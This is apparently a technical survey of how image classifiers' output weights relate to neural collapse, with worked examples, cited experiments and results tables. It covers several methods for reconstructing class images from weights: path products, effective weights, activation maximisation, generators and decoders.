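The paper's formula averages over individual images, but the values look more like distances between weight vectors and class means, all scaled to length 1. This is because a classifier in the same comparison that uses the class means as its weights scores 0, even though its features vary within each class. If so, the angles between weight vectors and class means are about 45° and 54° for cross-entropy. The distances for the other losses are close to what complete collapse would give. Without centring, perpendicular ReLU class means would produce distances of 0.10 for ten classes and 0.01 for 100.

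Koromilas and colleagues attribute imperfect alignment to the network's freedom to rescale its output weights and features. If weight decay applies to the output weights but nothing effectively limits the features, the network can lower the penalty by shrinking the weights and lengthening the features, without changing any logit or improving any angle. Zhu and colleagues rely on weight decay in earlier layers to prevent this, but Koromilas and colleagues disagree that it does. They accept that penalising weights, features and biases together would work in principle, but consider it hard to tune.

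Unequal class sizes break the symmetry on which the argument for self-duality depends. Each class's contribution to the sum for w_k then depends on its number of pictures as well as its probabilities, so the subtracted part is generally no longer the average of the other class means. Training towards collapse can still help. When the rarest CIFAR10 class had a hundredth as many pictures as the most common one, accuracy was 70.2% with cross-entropy and 77.3% with NTCE.

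The alignment measurements so far all used training pictures. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) reports that the features of test pictures do not collapse in a ResNet-18 on CIFAR10. In several settings, more collapse on the training data went with worse performance on test data or on new tasks. Complete collapse on test data would require perfect accuracy, because a misclassified picture cannot have its features at the mean of its own class. The average distance between w_k and the features of its class will therefore usually be larger for test pictures.

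The second property is geometrically impossible with very many classes, because a space with d dimensions can hold at most d + 1 vectors equally spaced in this way. A ResNet typically has 2,048 features, which is enough for ImageNet's 1,000 classes but not for the 21,841 classes of the larger ImageNet-21K. Méndez and colleagues reuse the output weights of networks trained on ImageNet-21K and acknowledge that the conditions for neural collapse are not fully met.

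They also compared the weight vectors with vectors that a text model computes from the class names. For each of 1,000 classes, they found the nearest neighbours in both sets and measured the overlap. The overlap with the text neighbours was larger for the weights than for averages of up to 50 image feature vectors per class. Under complete collapse, all classes would be equally far apart and none would have nearest neighbours, so this agreement depends on collapse being incomplete. It shows that the weights retain information about which classes are similar. It doesn't show that w_k represents its class better than the full class mean would, because training used far more images than the averages did.

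### What the weights can recover

If self-duality holds, the class mean in feature space is

μ_k = w_k/α + μ.

This has the same form as Zarei Sabzevar and colleagues' fit with one scale and one offset. That fit leaves an error on raw digits, but under complete collapse it is exact and the average distance to the class falls to zero. The output weights alone don't determine α or μ, so finding them still requires some feature vectors.

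The recovered mean need not contain much information about the class. Zhu and colleagues fixed the output weights in an equally spaced arrangement before training, trained only the earlier layers, and lost almost no accuracy. Each w_k then matches the features of its class even though no picture influenced it. They also found collapse in networks trained on random labels, where a class is an arbitrary set of pictures with no typical appearance. A close match may therefore mean only that the earlier layers have learned to map certain pictures to a particular place in feature space, and information about what those pictures look like has to come from those layers.

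Complete collapse also removes the differences within a class. If a slanted 3 and an upright 3 have the same feature vector, no method can tell from that vector which one was the input. Earlier layers retain more of these differences. *Understanding Deep Representation Learning via Layerwise Feature Compression and Discrimination* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that, in networks whose layers are all linear, within-class variation relative to the separation between classes shrinks by a roughly constant factor from each layer to the next. The proof assumes nearly perpendicular inputs and certain conditions on the trained weights. The paper also reports a similar pattern in the deeper layers of nonlinear networks.

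Even an exact class mean in feature space is a list of hidden-neuron outputs, so turning it into an image requires a map from features back to pixels.

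## How can a deep network's output weights be turned into an image?

There are four main ways to turn a deep network's output weights into an image. One can multiply the weights of successive layers, compute the linear map that the network applies to one particular input, search for an image that produces a high logit for the class, or train a second network to translate features into images. These methods differ in how much of the image comes from the classifier and how much the method adds.

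A tiny network makes the differences easy to follow. Its pictures have two pixels, each black (0) or white (1). Class k contains the pictures whose pixels differ, (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the other class contains (0, 0) and (1, 1). Two hidden neurons compute

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁),

and the output neuron of class k adds them, so w_k = (1, 1). The logit is |x₁ − x₂|, which is 1 for both pictures of class k and 0 for the other two.

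### Multiplying weights along all paths

In a fully connected network with two hidden layers, a path from pixel i to output neuron k runs through one neuron j in the first hidden layer and one neuron l in the second. Multiplying the three weights on each path and adding up the products gives one number per pixel:

v_k(i) = Σ_l Σ_j w_k(l) W₂(l, j) W₁(j, i),

where W₁ and W₂ are the weight matrices of the two hidden layers. The result has as many entries as the input and can be displayed as a weight image.

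*Deep learning systems as complex networks* (Testolin, Piccolini and Suweis, 2018) applied this formula to hidden neurons. The network learned from MNIST digits without labels and had hidden layers of 500, 500 and 2,000 neurons, so 250,000 paths connect each pixel to each neuron in the third layer. The images for first-layer neurons showed small blobs and strokes, and those for deeper neurons showed edges and digit shapes. Many third-layer neurons had exactly the same image, which Testolin and colleagues took as a sign that the layer was larger than necessary. The formula also applies to output neurons, with one more matrix.

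Unlike comparisons in feature space, path products don't depend on the arbitrary scale of each hidden ReLU neuron.

However, the formula leaves out the nonlinear steps. In the two-pixel network, the path through h₁ contributes (1, −1) and the path through h₂ contributes (−1, 1). These contributions add up to (0, 0), a blank image, although the network classifies all four pictures correctly.

Path products describe what a ReLU network would compute if every hidden neuron were active. If both hidden neurons had a bias of 1, the ReLU would never cut them off for pixel values between 0 and 1, the logit would be 2 for every picture, and the blank image would be accurate. That network would have the same weights as the original, so path products cannot distinguish a perfect classifier from a useless one. No other single weight image would describe the perfect classifier accurately either, because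 no linear classifier can separate these two classes.

### Effective weights for one input

For a given input, each ReLU neuron either passes its value on unchanged or outputs zero. Removing the inactive neurons leaves a linear network, and multiplying the weights along its remaining paths gives the effective weights:

e_k(x) = W₁ᵀ D₁ W₂ᵀ D₂ w_k.

D₁ and D₂ are diagonal matrices with a 1 for each neuron that is active for input x and a 0 for the rest. The logit is then exactly e_k(x)·x plus a constant that comes from the biases. In the two-pixel network, only h₁ is active for the input (1, 0), so the effective weights are (1, −1). For (0, 1), only h₂ is active, so the weights are (−1, 1).

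These weights also apply to other inputs that activate the same neurons. Chu, Hu and colleagues (2018) proved in *Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks* that the inputs sharing an activation pattern form a convex polytope, a region with flat sides. While the pattern is fixed, the value entering each hidden neuron is a linear function of the pixels. Whether a neuron is active therefore depends on a linear inequality, and these inequalities together bound the region. A ReLU network is thus a collection of linear classifiers, each applying in its own region.

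The number of regions in use can be small. Chu and colleagues trained networks with ten hidden neurons, which allow up to 1,024 patterns. Pictures of ankle boots and bags produced 78 patterns, and pictures of coats and pullovers produced 23. About half of the test pictures they sampled had exactly the same effective weights as their nearest neighbour. In networks with thousands of hidden neurons, nearly every photograph probably has its own pattern.

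For boots and bags, the effective weights highlighted the ankle and heel of the boot and the upper left corner of the bag. Comparison with the average pictures suggested that these weights showed differences between the classes. Within its region, each image of effective weights shows the weights of a linear model, so a large weight may again serve only to cancel variation in other pixels.

The output weights contribute very little to these images. The networks had hidden layers of eight and two neurons, so w_k had two entries. Every effective weight image was a mixture of the eight first-layer weight images, and w_k influenced only the proportions. In general, each neuron in the last hidden layer has its own effective weight image for a given input, and w_k determines how much of each to add or subtract.

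### Convolution, pooling and biases

The effective weights of a ReLU network are also the gradient of the logit with respect to the pixels, so standard training software can compute them. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, set out the rules for passing this gradient backwards through each kind of layer:

- In a convolutional layer, each pixel collects a contribution from every position of the weight grid that covers it, which amounts to a convolution with the flipped grid.
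- ReLU passes the gradient through active neurons and blocks it at the others.
- Max pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small patch, sends the whole gradient to the position that held that value.

For example, if a patch contains 0.2, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.4, max pooling outputs 0.9 and the effective weights within the patch are (0, 1, 0, 0). With average pooling, the weights would be (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼). With max pooling, the activation pattern must also include which position had the largest value, because the weights change abruptly when a different position becomes the largest.

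*AdjointBackMapV2* (Wan and Choe, 2021) also includes the biases. It treats all the biases of a trained network as extra inputs that never change, so each class has one effective weight per pixel and one per bias. For a VGG7, a small convolutional network, this gives 3,072 weights for the pixels of a colour photograph and 384 for the biases. Batch normalisation, which rescales each channel, uses fixed numbers after training, so it can be absorbed into the weights and biases beforehand. Max pooling becomes a convolution with a grid that has a single 1 at the position of the largest value.

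Wan and Choe checked the calculation on three networks using all 10,000 CIFAR10 test photographs. Multiplying the extended input by the effective weights reproduced the value the network computed to within 1% for over 99.97% of neurons in every layer, and they attribute the remaining differences to rounding. The VGG7 and one of the two residual networks used average pooling, so the support for max pooling comes mainly from the proof.

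Wan and Choe call this "reconstruction", but they reconstruct the neuron's output rather than an image of the class. A weight image can reproduce a logit exactly and still look like noise. The pixel part may account for only some of the logit, because the bias weights change with the activation pattern too.

### What averaging over a class loses

Effective weights apply to a single input, so one way to get an image for the whole class is to average them over the class's training pictures. In the two-pixel network, the effective weights (1, −1) and (−1, 1) average to (0, 0), the same blank image that path products gave.

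The average also fails to account for the logits. Leaving aside the biases,

average logit = ē_k·μ_k + Σ_i Cov(e_k(i), x(i)),

where ē_k is the average of the effective weights, μ_k is the class mean in pixels, and the covariances are taken over the pictures of the class. In the example, ē_k·μ_k is 0. Each pixel has a weight of 1 when it is white and −1 when it is black, which gives a covariance of ½ per pixel and accounts for the whole average logit of 1. Averaging discards precisely this tendency of the weights to follow the input.

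Digits drawn in different positions could have the same effect. If a network responds to a vertical stroke wherever it appears, the positive weights on the stroke in one picture may fall on the same pixels as the negative weights beside it in another, and cancel when averaged. Averaging absolute values prevents the cancellation but no longer shows whether ink at a pixel counts for or against the class. Chu and colleagues instead show the effective weights for the region that contains the most pictures, which gives an image that is exact only for the part of the class in that region.

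### Searching for an image with a high logit

Activation maximisation starts from some image and changes its pixels step by step to raise a chosen neuron's output, while the network's weights stay fixed. It uses the same gradient as before, but recomputes it after every step, so the search can move from one activation pattern to another. Simonyan and colleagues trace the idea to work from 2009 on networks trained without labels. They applied it to a convolutional network trained on 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes, looking for the image I that maximises

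S_k(I) − λ‖I‖²,

where S_k is the logit of class k and λ sets how strongly to penalise large pixel values. They had subtracted the average photograph from all training inputs, so the search started from an image of zeros, and they added the average back to the result. The resulting images combined several aspects of a class's appearance in one picture.

For a network with no hidden layer, this search returns the weight image. The objective is w_k·x + b_k − λ‖x‖², and its slope is zero at

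x = w_k/(2λ).

Adding the average picture μ gives μ + w_k/(2λ), which has the same form as the centres αw_k + u that Zarei Sabzevar and colleagues fitted to digits. They chose the scale α and offset u to bring the centres close to real pictures, whereas here the researcher chooses λ.

The penalty matters because a logit usually has no maximum. In a ReLU network without biases, doubling all the pixel values doubles the logit, so without a penalty the image could grow forever. In the two-pixel network with centred inputs, the search ends at (1, −1)/(2λ) or (−1, 1)/(2λ), depending on where it starts. With λ = 1 and the average (½, ½) added back, these are (1, 0) and (0, 1), the two pictures of the class. With λ = 0.1 they are (5.5, −4.5) and (−4.5, 5.5), which aren't possible pictures. The network determines the direction of the change from the average, and λ determines its size, which affects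 whether the result looks like an input.

One search finds only one of the two pictures. If it starts from an image of all zeros, it finds neither, because both hidden neurons are at the point where ReLU switches on, and most software sets the slope there to zero. A small random change to the starting image avoids this.

Simonyan and colleagues maximised the logit rather than the softmax probability because the probability also rises when the scores of other classes fall. When they tried maximising the probability, the images were less clear. A drawback of using the logit is that the image also depends on the component that all output weight vectors share, which has no effect on the probabilities. Maximising the probability would remove that influence, but the image would then also reflect evidence against other classes.

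### Adding knowledge of what images look like

The penalty on large values does not constrain how neighbouring pixels relate, so the search can use patterns that no photograph contains. Later methods add an image prior, a preference for results that resemble real images. A simple prior penalises squared differences between neighbouring pixels, which makes the result smoother.

A stronger constraint restricts the search to images that can be produced by a generator, a network that turns a short vector, or code, into an image. The search then changes the code rather than the pixels, so every candidate already looks more or less like a photograph. Schneider and Vlachos (2022), in *Explaining Classifiers by Constructing Familiar Concepts*, describe such a method, which uses a generator trained beforehand on natural images, and find its results more recognisable than those of searches with simpler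 penalties. They also warn that generators introduce distortions, which a viewer may mistake for properties of the classifier. Convincing detail, such as fur or feathers, may also come from the generator even if the classifier ignores it.

Suhail, Tang and Sethi (2024), in *Network Inversion and Its Applications*, avoid this by training a new generator for each classifier without showing it any real images. The generator receives random numbers along with a code for the desired class. The classifier stays fixed, and the generator's loss has four parts:

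- the cross-entropy between the classifier's output and the desired class;
- the difference between the classifier's probabilities and a randomly chosen set of probabilities in which the desired class comes first;
- the average cosine between the features of different generated images, which is low when the images are varied;
- a penalty that pushes these features towards being perpendicular to each other.

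The last two parts are included because cross-entropy alone would let the generator keep producing the same successful image. In the two-pixel example, they should encourage the generator to find both (1, 0) and (0, 1).

Suhail and colleagues tested the method on convolutional classifiers for MNIST, FashionMNIST, CIFAR10 and a collection of house numbers. They report a figure for one experiment, in which the classifier assigned over 95% of the generated images to the desired class. Yet they describe the images as "unlike anything the model was trained on". The variety of the images depended on the loss. With one setting, the features of each class formed two clusters, and giving the cosine term more weight produced more clusters. The number of clusters is therefore weak evidence of how many kinds of 3 the classifier distinguishes.

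To get images that resemble the training data, Suhail and colleagues added further terms. Two apply to images in general and favour similar neighbouring pixels and values between 0 and 1. Others use the classifier, and favour images that it still recognises after a small disturbance and that produce only a small gradient with respect to its weights, as one would expect of a picture it has already learned. The generator then produced recognisable digits and clothes, although the quality fell as the classifier's training set grew. The classifier therefore contains information about what its classes look like, but searching only for a high score doesn't recover it.

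### Training a decoder

A decoder is a network that learns to turn features back into images. In *Explaining Neural Networks by Decoding Layer Activations*, Schneider and Vlachos (2020) call their version ClaDec, short for classifier-decoder. They run training images through a fixed classifier, take one layer's activations, and train the decoder to minimise the squared difference between its output and the original image.

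Because such a decoder is trained to minimise squared error, its best output for a feature vector shared by several pictures is their average. Under complete neural collapse, all training pictures of a class have the same features, so an ideal decoder returns the average picture of the class. It would do so even if the classifier recognised the class by a single pixel or had been trained on random labels, because the classifier determines which pictures share a feature vector and the decoder supplies what they look like.

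The decoder also blurs the image. To separate the decoder's limitations from the classifier's, Schneider and Vlachos train an ordinary autoencoder with the same architecture, whose encoder learns to preserve the image rather than classify it. Only differences between its reconstructions and ClaDec's count as evidence about the classifier. For handbags, both lost the fine texture, so its absence from the ClaDec image is not evidence that the classifier does not use texture. The autoencoder preserved the shades of grey but ClaDec did not, which suggests that the classifier makes little use of them.

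They also trained a new classifier on each set of reconstructions and measured its accuracy. The table shows the results for reconstructions from the output layer, which has one number per class. The first row comes from the 2020 experiments and the others from 2022. The two papers report errors on different scales.

| Network and data | Reconstruction error, ClaDec / autoencoder | Accuracy of new classifier, ClaDec / autoencoder |
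|---|---|---|
| VGG-5, FashionMNIST | 28.6 / 8.48 | 89% / 83% |
| VGG-11, FashionMNIST | 0.240 / 0.038 | 90.5% / 91.7% |
| VGG-11, MNIST | 0.374 / 0.028 | 99.3% / 98.9% |
| VGG-11, CIFAR100 | 0.16 / 0.12 | 31% / 37% |
| ResNet-10, FashionMNIST | 0.144 / 0.029 | 91.6% / 92.2% |
| ResNet-10, MNIST | 0.172 / 0.019 | 99.5% / 98.3% |
| ResNet-10, CIFAR100 | 0.185 / 0.071 | 38.9% / 50.8% |

ClaDec always reconstructs the original less accurately than the autoencoder does. Its images were easier to classify in the 2020 experiment, though, which Schneider and Vlachos interpret as evidence that the images preserve what matters for the task. The later results at the output layer are mixed. The advantage usually returns one layer earlier, for instance 60.2% against 53.2% for the ResNet-10 on CIFAR100. Such an advantage is not very surprising, because the classifier learned from labels and the autoencoder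 never saw any.

Poor reconstructions from the output layer can result from a weak decoder, even when the details are still present. *Understanding Invariance via Feedforward Inversion of Discriminatively Trained Classifiers* (2021) decodes images from logits alone and attributes earlier failures to weaker decoders. Its reconstructions show a good deal about individual images, including how objects are arranged in a scene. They are considerably better for robust classifiers, which are trained to withstand small deliberate changes to their inputs.

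### Decoding an ideal output

The methods so far decode the features or logits of a real picture, but reconstructing a class requires a vector that stands for the class. Thurn, Jefferson and Erdmenger (2024), in *Opening the Black Box*, use the ideal output for a digit, in which that digit's output neuron has its maximum value. They decode it with a cascade of small networks, each trained to recover the values of one layer from those of the next. The first small network turns the ideal output into plausible values for the last hidden layer, the second uses these to produce values for the layer before it, and so on back to the pixels. The cascade produced an image of each digit from a fully connected MNIST classifier with ten hidden layers and 96% accuracy.

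The same cascade can show where a mistake arises. When the classifier mistook a 5 for a 6, the top bar joined the body across the images from successive layers, and the connection became smoother until the digit resembled a 6.

The small networks were trained on the values that real digits produce. A confident classifier's output for a real 3 is already close to the ideal output, so the ideal output resembles the decoder's training data. The decoded image is likely to be a typical, confidently classified 3. The output weights influence the image only indirectly, through the outputs on which the cascade was trained.

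### Feeding the weights themselves to a decoder

ClaDec and the cascade decode activations, but a feature decoder could also take w_k directly, since w_k has as many entries as the feature vector. The decoder would treat w_k as the features of an image, but the raw w_k is unlike any feature vector it was trained on.

In the earlier example of three collapsed classes, w_1 could be (2, −1, −1), while the features of class 1 are (1, 0, 0). Replacing the negative entries of w_1 with zero gives (2, 0, 0), which is twice as long as the features. Dividing w_1 by 3 and adding the global mean (⅓, ⅓, ⅓) gives exactly (1, 0, 0). In practice, the fit that Zarei Sabzevar and colleagues used for pixels could supply the scale and offset.

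A good match with the average features is still not enough if the class has several distinct kinds of picture. In the two-pixel network, the features are (1, 0) and (0, 1) for the two pictures of class k, and (0, 0) for both pictures of the other class. The best decoder returns the first two pictures exactly and the average (½, ½) for the third feature vector. A linear decoder with biases can do this:

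image = (½ + ½h₁ − ½h₂, ½ − ½h₁ + ½h₂).

The output weights w_k = (1, 1) point in the same direction as the average features of class k, (½, ½). But given any multiple of w_k, the decoder returns (½, ½), a uniform grey image, because the contributions of h₁ and h₂ cancel. The network gives this image a logit of 0, the lowest possible.

One can detect this failure before decoding by measuring the distance from the rescaled weight vector to the nearest feature vector of a real picture and comparing it with the usual distance between neighbouring pictures of the class. Here the rescaled vector (½, ½) is 0.71 away from all three feature vectors that occur. If the vector is close to real features, the mean features of the class are also worth decoding, because an identical picture would mean that the weights add nothing to the mean.

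### Testing whether an image is faithful

If an image is meant to show what a network has learned about a class, the network should at least assign the image to that class. Images found by activation maximisation usually pass this test because the search optimises for it. More than 95% of the strange images from Suhail and colleagues' first generator also passed, so passing is weak evidence that an image resembles the class.

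Decoded images can look right to people but still be classified poorly. For a decoder trained only to reproduce clothing pictures from a VGG's last convolutional layer, Schneider and Vlachos list a classification loss of 4.4 for the original classifier on the decoded images. If this is an average cross-entropy, it is worse than the 2.3 that a classifier would get by giving all ten classes equal probability. The figure may be unreliable, because other rows of the same table don't match the paper's formula. When they trained the decoder only to produce images that the classifier labels correctly, this loss fell to zero, but people could no longer recognise the images. Training for both aims together brought back recognisable shapes.

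Closeness to real inputs is a separate requirement. One way to judge it is to compare the image's distance from the nearest training picture of its class with the same distance for real test pictures. Methods that use decoders or image priors partly build in this closeness, because they have learned from real images or assume some of their properties.

One can find out how much the method contributes by repeating it with an untrained classifier. Schneider and Vlachos did this for ClaDec by stopping the classifier's training at different points and training a new decoder each time.

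| Epochs of classifier training | Classifier accuracy | Reconstruction error | Accuracy of new classifier trained on the reconstructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 5.445 | 85.0% |
| 1 | 50.6% | 6.417 | 88.0% |
| 4 | 88.5% | 6.608 | 89.3% |
| 16 | 90.2% | 6.233 | 89.6% |
| 64 | 90.4% | 6.081 | 89.5% |

The untrained classifier gave the most accurate reconstructions. Random weights mix the pixels but roughly preserve the distances between pictures, so a trained decoder can undo much of the mixing. Training the classifier removes details not needed for classification. Thurn and colleagues likewise recover digits from several layers deep in untrained networks, as long as the initial weights are neither too small nor too large. A lifelike reconstruction therefore doesn't show that a classifier has learned what its classes look like, though the rise from 85.0% to 89.5% in the last column does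 reflect training.

To isolate the effect of the output weights, one can keep the earlier layers and replace only w_k, rather than randomising the whole network. The replacement can be another class's weight vector or a random vector of the same length. If a decoder or an image prior still produces a convincing 3 from the random vector, the 3 did not come from w_k.

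## What do fully connected and convolutional networks turn out to rely on?

Fully connected digit classifiers rely largely on where the ink is. Ink at a given place counts as evidence for one digit and against others, much as in networks without hidden layers. Convolutional networks rely more on local patterns that can appear in many places. The evidence for this difference is indirect, because most studies examine only one kind of network, and they differ in the pictures they use and how they make images. The difference also depends on the data, since a fully connected network can learn the same local filters as a convolutional one if its inputs favour them.

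### Path images of fully connected networks

In *How and what to learn* (2022), Feng, Zhang and colleagues computed the path products from the pixels to each output neuron and displayed them as images. They trained their networks without gradients, by changing one randomly chosen weight at a time and keeping the change only if it lowered the total error on all training pictures.

In the simplest test, each of three classes was a single picture with a bright circle in a different place. The image for each output neuron showed all three circles, with that neuron's own circle positive and the other two negative. A network with 600 hidden neurons gave the same result when it learned one picture each of three digits. With ten digits, each neuron's own digit remained recognisable, but the other nine overlapped in a single negative region.

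Feng and colleagues call this structure "holographic" because each output neuron seems to store every training picture. A simpler explanation is that their error function trains each output neuron to give a positive score to its own picture and a negative score of the same size to each of the others. This explanation also shows that gradient descent is not needed to produce images with other classes subtracted.

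A second test shows what such images can miss. The three circles were now in the same place and differed only in brightness, with values of 1, 2 and 3. In a linear network, the score for the middle brightness is always halfway between the other two scores, so it can never be the highest. A network with S-shaped tanh neurons solved the problem by combining two groups of hidden neurons, one whose output rises with brightness and one whose output falls:

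| Brightness | Rising neuron | Falling neuron | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | about −1 | about 1 | about 0 |
| 2 | positive | positive | positive |
| 3 | about 1 | about −1 | about 0 |

The two groups have opposite weights on the circle, so they nearly cancel in the path image. The circle that remains visible comes from a third group. The image therefore leaves out the neurons that contribute most to recognising the class, as in the two-pixel network whose path image was blank.

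The same may happen with real digits. Feng and colleagues trained a linear and a tanh network of the same size on the same 600 MNIST pictures, tuning each separately. Both classified all the training pictures correctly, and the tanh network was about 8% more accurate on test pictures. Yet path images made the same way from both networks showed no obvious difference, so they did not show what the nonlinear neurons had added. Networks with two and three hidden layers also gave recognisable digits.

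These images combine the weights of all layers. They do not show whether the 600 output weights of a class resemble anything by themselves.

### Output weights as evidence for and against a digit

In *Neural Ideals and Neural Codes*, Yerrapati, Dixit and Shukla (2026) looked at the output weights and the hidden neurons separately. Their MNIST network had hidden layers of 64 and 16 ReLU neurons, so each digit had 16 output weights. For each hidden neuron, they averaged the training images that activated it and subtracted the average of those that did not. They then read a positive output weight as support for a digit and a negative one as evidence against it.

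No digit depended on a single neuron. The strongest weights they describe include these:

| Digit | Neurons with positive weights | Neurons with negative weights |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6, 8 | 4, 5 |
| 1 | 2, 6, 7 | 5 |
| 3 | 3 | 8 |
| 6 | 2, 3 | 1, 4, 5 |
| 9 | 1 | 2, 3 |

The sign of a single weight is uncertain evidence, because adding the same vector to all ten weight vectors can change it without affecting any prediction. For example, neuron 5's negative weights for 0, 1 and 6 might partly reflect such a shared vector. Adding a shared vector does not change the difference between two digits' weights. Neurons 1, 2 and 3 each have weights of opposite sign for 6 and 9, so their outputs help to tell these two digits apart.

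A large negative weight also may not affect the score for pictures of the digit itself. If neurons 1, 4 and 5 are inactive whenever the input is a 6, their weights contribute nothing to the "6" score of a real 6 and would only lower that score for other digits. Checking this would require multiplying each weight by the neuron's average output for each digit.

The average pictures reveal even less about what a neuron computes. If a neuron responded to one pixel that is white mainly in 0s, the average of the pictures that activate it would still show a whole 0. Untrained neurons would also produce blurred digits, since any average of digits does. Yerrapati and colleagues don't report the network's accuracy or compare it with an untrained network, so the digit-like shapes are not evidence that the neurons learned those shapes in training.

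### Why convolutional class images repeat their parts

A convolutional network applies the same filter everywhere, and global average pooling then adds up the responses regardless of position. Consider a row of seven pixels and a filter that detects a white pixel followed by a black one:

h = (1/6) Σ ReLU(x_i − x_(i+1)),

where i runs from 1 to 6. Suppose every training picture of the class contains one such edge, for instance (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0). Its score is 1/6, and it stays 1/6 if the edge moves one pixel to the right. The striped picture (1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1) has three edges and scores 3/6. A search for the highest score therefore produces stripes, although no picture of the class has any. In a classifier of dog photographs, the same effect could produce several eyes and muzzles in no natural arrangement.

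Max pooling over the whole row removes the reward for repetition, because both pictures then score 1, but it still doesn't determine where the edge should be.

Path products work even less well here than in fully connected networks. Without the ReLU, the sum above becomes (x_1 − x_7)/6, and the five pixels in between have a weight of zero. In general, as the filter slides across the image, every pixel away from the border is multiplied by each filter weight exactly once. These pixels therefore all have the same total weight, so the path image is uniform except near the edges, whatever the class.

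Real convolutional networks keep some information about position. Neurons in deep layers respond to large areas and can detect an arrangement of parts, such as a loop below a stroke. Flattening instead of pooling preserves coarse positions, and the image border provides a reference point. Repeated parts in a class image may come from pooling and the search method, so they are weak evidence that the network ignores how parts fit together.

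### Images of single channels

Shu (2026), in *Adjoint Inversion Reveals Holographic Superposition and Destructive Interference in CNN Classifiers*, gives each channel an image by starting from a real photograph. The classifier's weights stay fixed, and the method has four steps:

1. Run the photograph through the network and record the feature map of every channel in the last convolutional stage.
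2. Keep one channel's map, set the others to zero, and pass it backwards through the network's derivatives. Without any correction, this gives the gradient of half the channel's summed squared activation with respect to the pixels.
3. At each boundary between stages, and again at the pixels, rescale every map to a standard mean and contrast, then apply a learned scale and offset.
4. Add up the resulting channel images, each weighted by its channel's share of the total activation.

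Training adjusts only the scales and offsets so that the sum matches the original photograph. The scales and offsets cannot create shapes on their own, because each one applies equally to every position in a map.

Shu tested four convolutional networks on five image collections. The table shows the structural similarity between reconstruction and original for two of the networks, ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt-Base.

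| Photographs | Shu's method | Trained decoder | Gradient without correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.417 / 0.432 | 0.159 / 0.120 | 0.048 / 0.037 |
| CIFAR100, enlarged | 0.676 / 0.696 | 0.698 / 0.712 | 0.045 / 0.076 |
| Birds | 0.548 / 0.477 | 0.435 / 0.362 | 0.050 / 0.061 |
| Cats and dogs | 0.521 / 0.376 | 0.435 / 0.431 | 0.035 / 0.041 |
| Dogs | 0.517 / 0.381 | 0.364 / 0.374 | 0.051 / 0.052 |

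The CIFAR100 ranking depends on the image size used for the comparison. In a separate test with a ResNet-18, Shu's method had a similarity of 0.329 and the decoder 0.603 when the images were enlarged. When Shu shrank the same reconstructions back to 32 × 32 pixels, Shu's method had 0.444 and the decoder 0.275.

### Do channels overlap and cancel?

The first of Shu's two claims about the channels is that they overlap. Each deep channel's image contains the whole scene, with its own colours, textures and emphasis. For bird photographs in ConvNeXt-Base, one shared picture accounted for 77.4% of the squared pixel values of all channel images on average. For cats and dogs in ResNet-50, it was 95.9%. The highest values from four kinds of scrambled data were 15.2% and 19.7%, respectively.

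Part of this overlap may come from the method. Each training step samples eight channels and compares their combined image with the full photograph, so the loss falls when each channel's image resembles the whole scene. All channels also send signals back through the same early layers, which respond to the whole photograph. With untrained corrections, the channel images were spread almost as widely over the picture, but the similarity of the reconstructed bird photographs fell from 0.378 to 0.014. The controls change the corrections but not the classifier, so they don't show how much overlap a classifier with random weights would produce.

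An experiment that didn't involve reconstructing images also supports redundancy. Shu kept only a tenth of ConvNeXt-Base's last-stage channels and trained new output weights on them. Accuracy on CIFAR100 fell only from 88.23% to 87.50% with carefully selected channels, and a random tenth did as well (87.51%), so no particular small set of channels seems essential for that task. This varies between networks and tasks, however. For a ResNet-18 classifying dog breeds, accuracy fell from 78.62% to 68.08% even with careful selection.

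The second claim concerns the output weights. Shu replaces the activation shares in step 4 with the output weights of the predicted class, which gives

class image = Σ w_k(m) V_m,

where V_m is the image of channel m. Suppose there are two channels and each image has one background pixel and one object pixel. If V_1 = (1, 1.2), V_2 = (1, 0.8) and the weights are 1 and −1, both parts contain the background, but their sum is (0, 0.4), which is entirely object.

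The bird photographs followed this pattern. In the images from positive weights alone and from negative weights alone, 42.5% of the squared pixel values lay on the bird, compared with 72.2% in their sum. Birds and pets covered roughly 40–55% of the photographs' area, so neither image alone favoured the bird. Shu found a similar increase in all four convolutional networks, for both birds and pets.

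Cancellation is therefore a well-supported description of these images, but it is less clear that the class's own weights are responsible. If all channel images contain about the same background, any set of weights that adds up to roughly zero will remove it. Repeating the calculation with another class's weights, or with the same weights in shuffled order, would show how much of the concentration on the animal is specific to the class. Shu compares the full sum only with its positive and negative parts. In a vision transformer, the full sum did not concentrate on the animal more than both of its parts did.

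The highlighted pixels also appear to affect the decision. Removing pixels from bird photographs in the order given by the class image lowered the classifier's score faster than removing them in the orders given by three established methods. The average score during removal was 0.164, compared with 0.409 for the best alternative. Yet all three alternatives matched the outline of the whole bird better. Together, these results suggest that the network relies on some parts of a bird much more than on others.

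To link channels to one such part, Shu marked the tail in a single photograph of a Birman cat and ranked the channels by how much of their image lay on it. Removing the top 70% lowered the average probability of "Birman" across the test pictures to 0.61, compared with 0.83 for a random 70% and 0.88 for the bottom 70%. The ranking therefore finds channels that matter for this breed, but these results don't show whether they matter because of the tail. A ranking based on a different body part could help answer that.

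Each of these images starts from a particular photograph. It shows how the output weights combine channels for that input, so it is not a reconstruction of a class from weights alone.

### When fully connected networks learn local filters

In *Data-driven emergence of convolutional structure in neural networks* (Ingrosso and Goldt, 2022), a fully connected network learned filters like those of a convolutional network. The inputs were artificial 28 × 28 pictures of irregular patches with fairly sharp edges. The two classes differed only in how quickly brightness varied across the picture, and patches were equally likely to appear anywhere. Both classes had the same uniform average, so the difference between class means, which an ordinary weight image starts from, was zero.

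A network with 100 hidden neurons classified over 98% of the pictures correctly. About half of its hidden neurons had large weights in only one small region, and the other half had wave-like weights across the whole picture. Ingrosso and Goldt measured this concentration with

Σ w_i⁴ / (Σ w_i²)²,

which is 1 if all the weight is on one pixel and 1/n if it is spread evenly over n pixels.

The local regions were spread across the picture, so neurons applied similar filters in different places. In a one-dimensional version of the task, with 100 pixels and ten million training inputs, these filters closely resembled those of a convolutional network. This is the most direct comparison of the two architectures, because both were trained on the same task and data.

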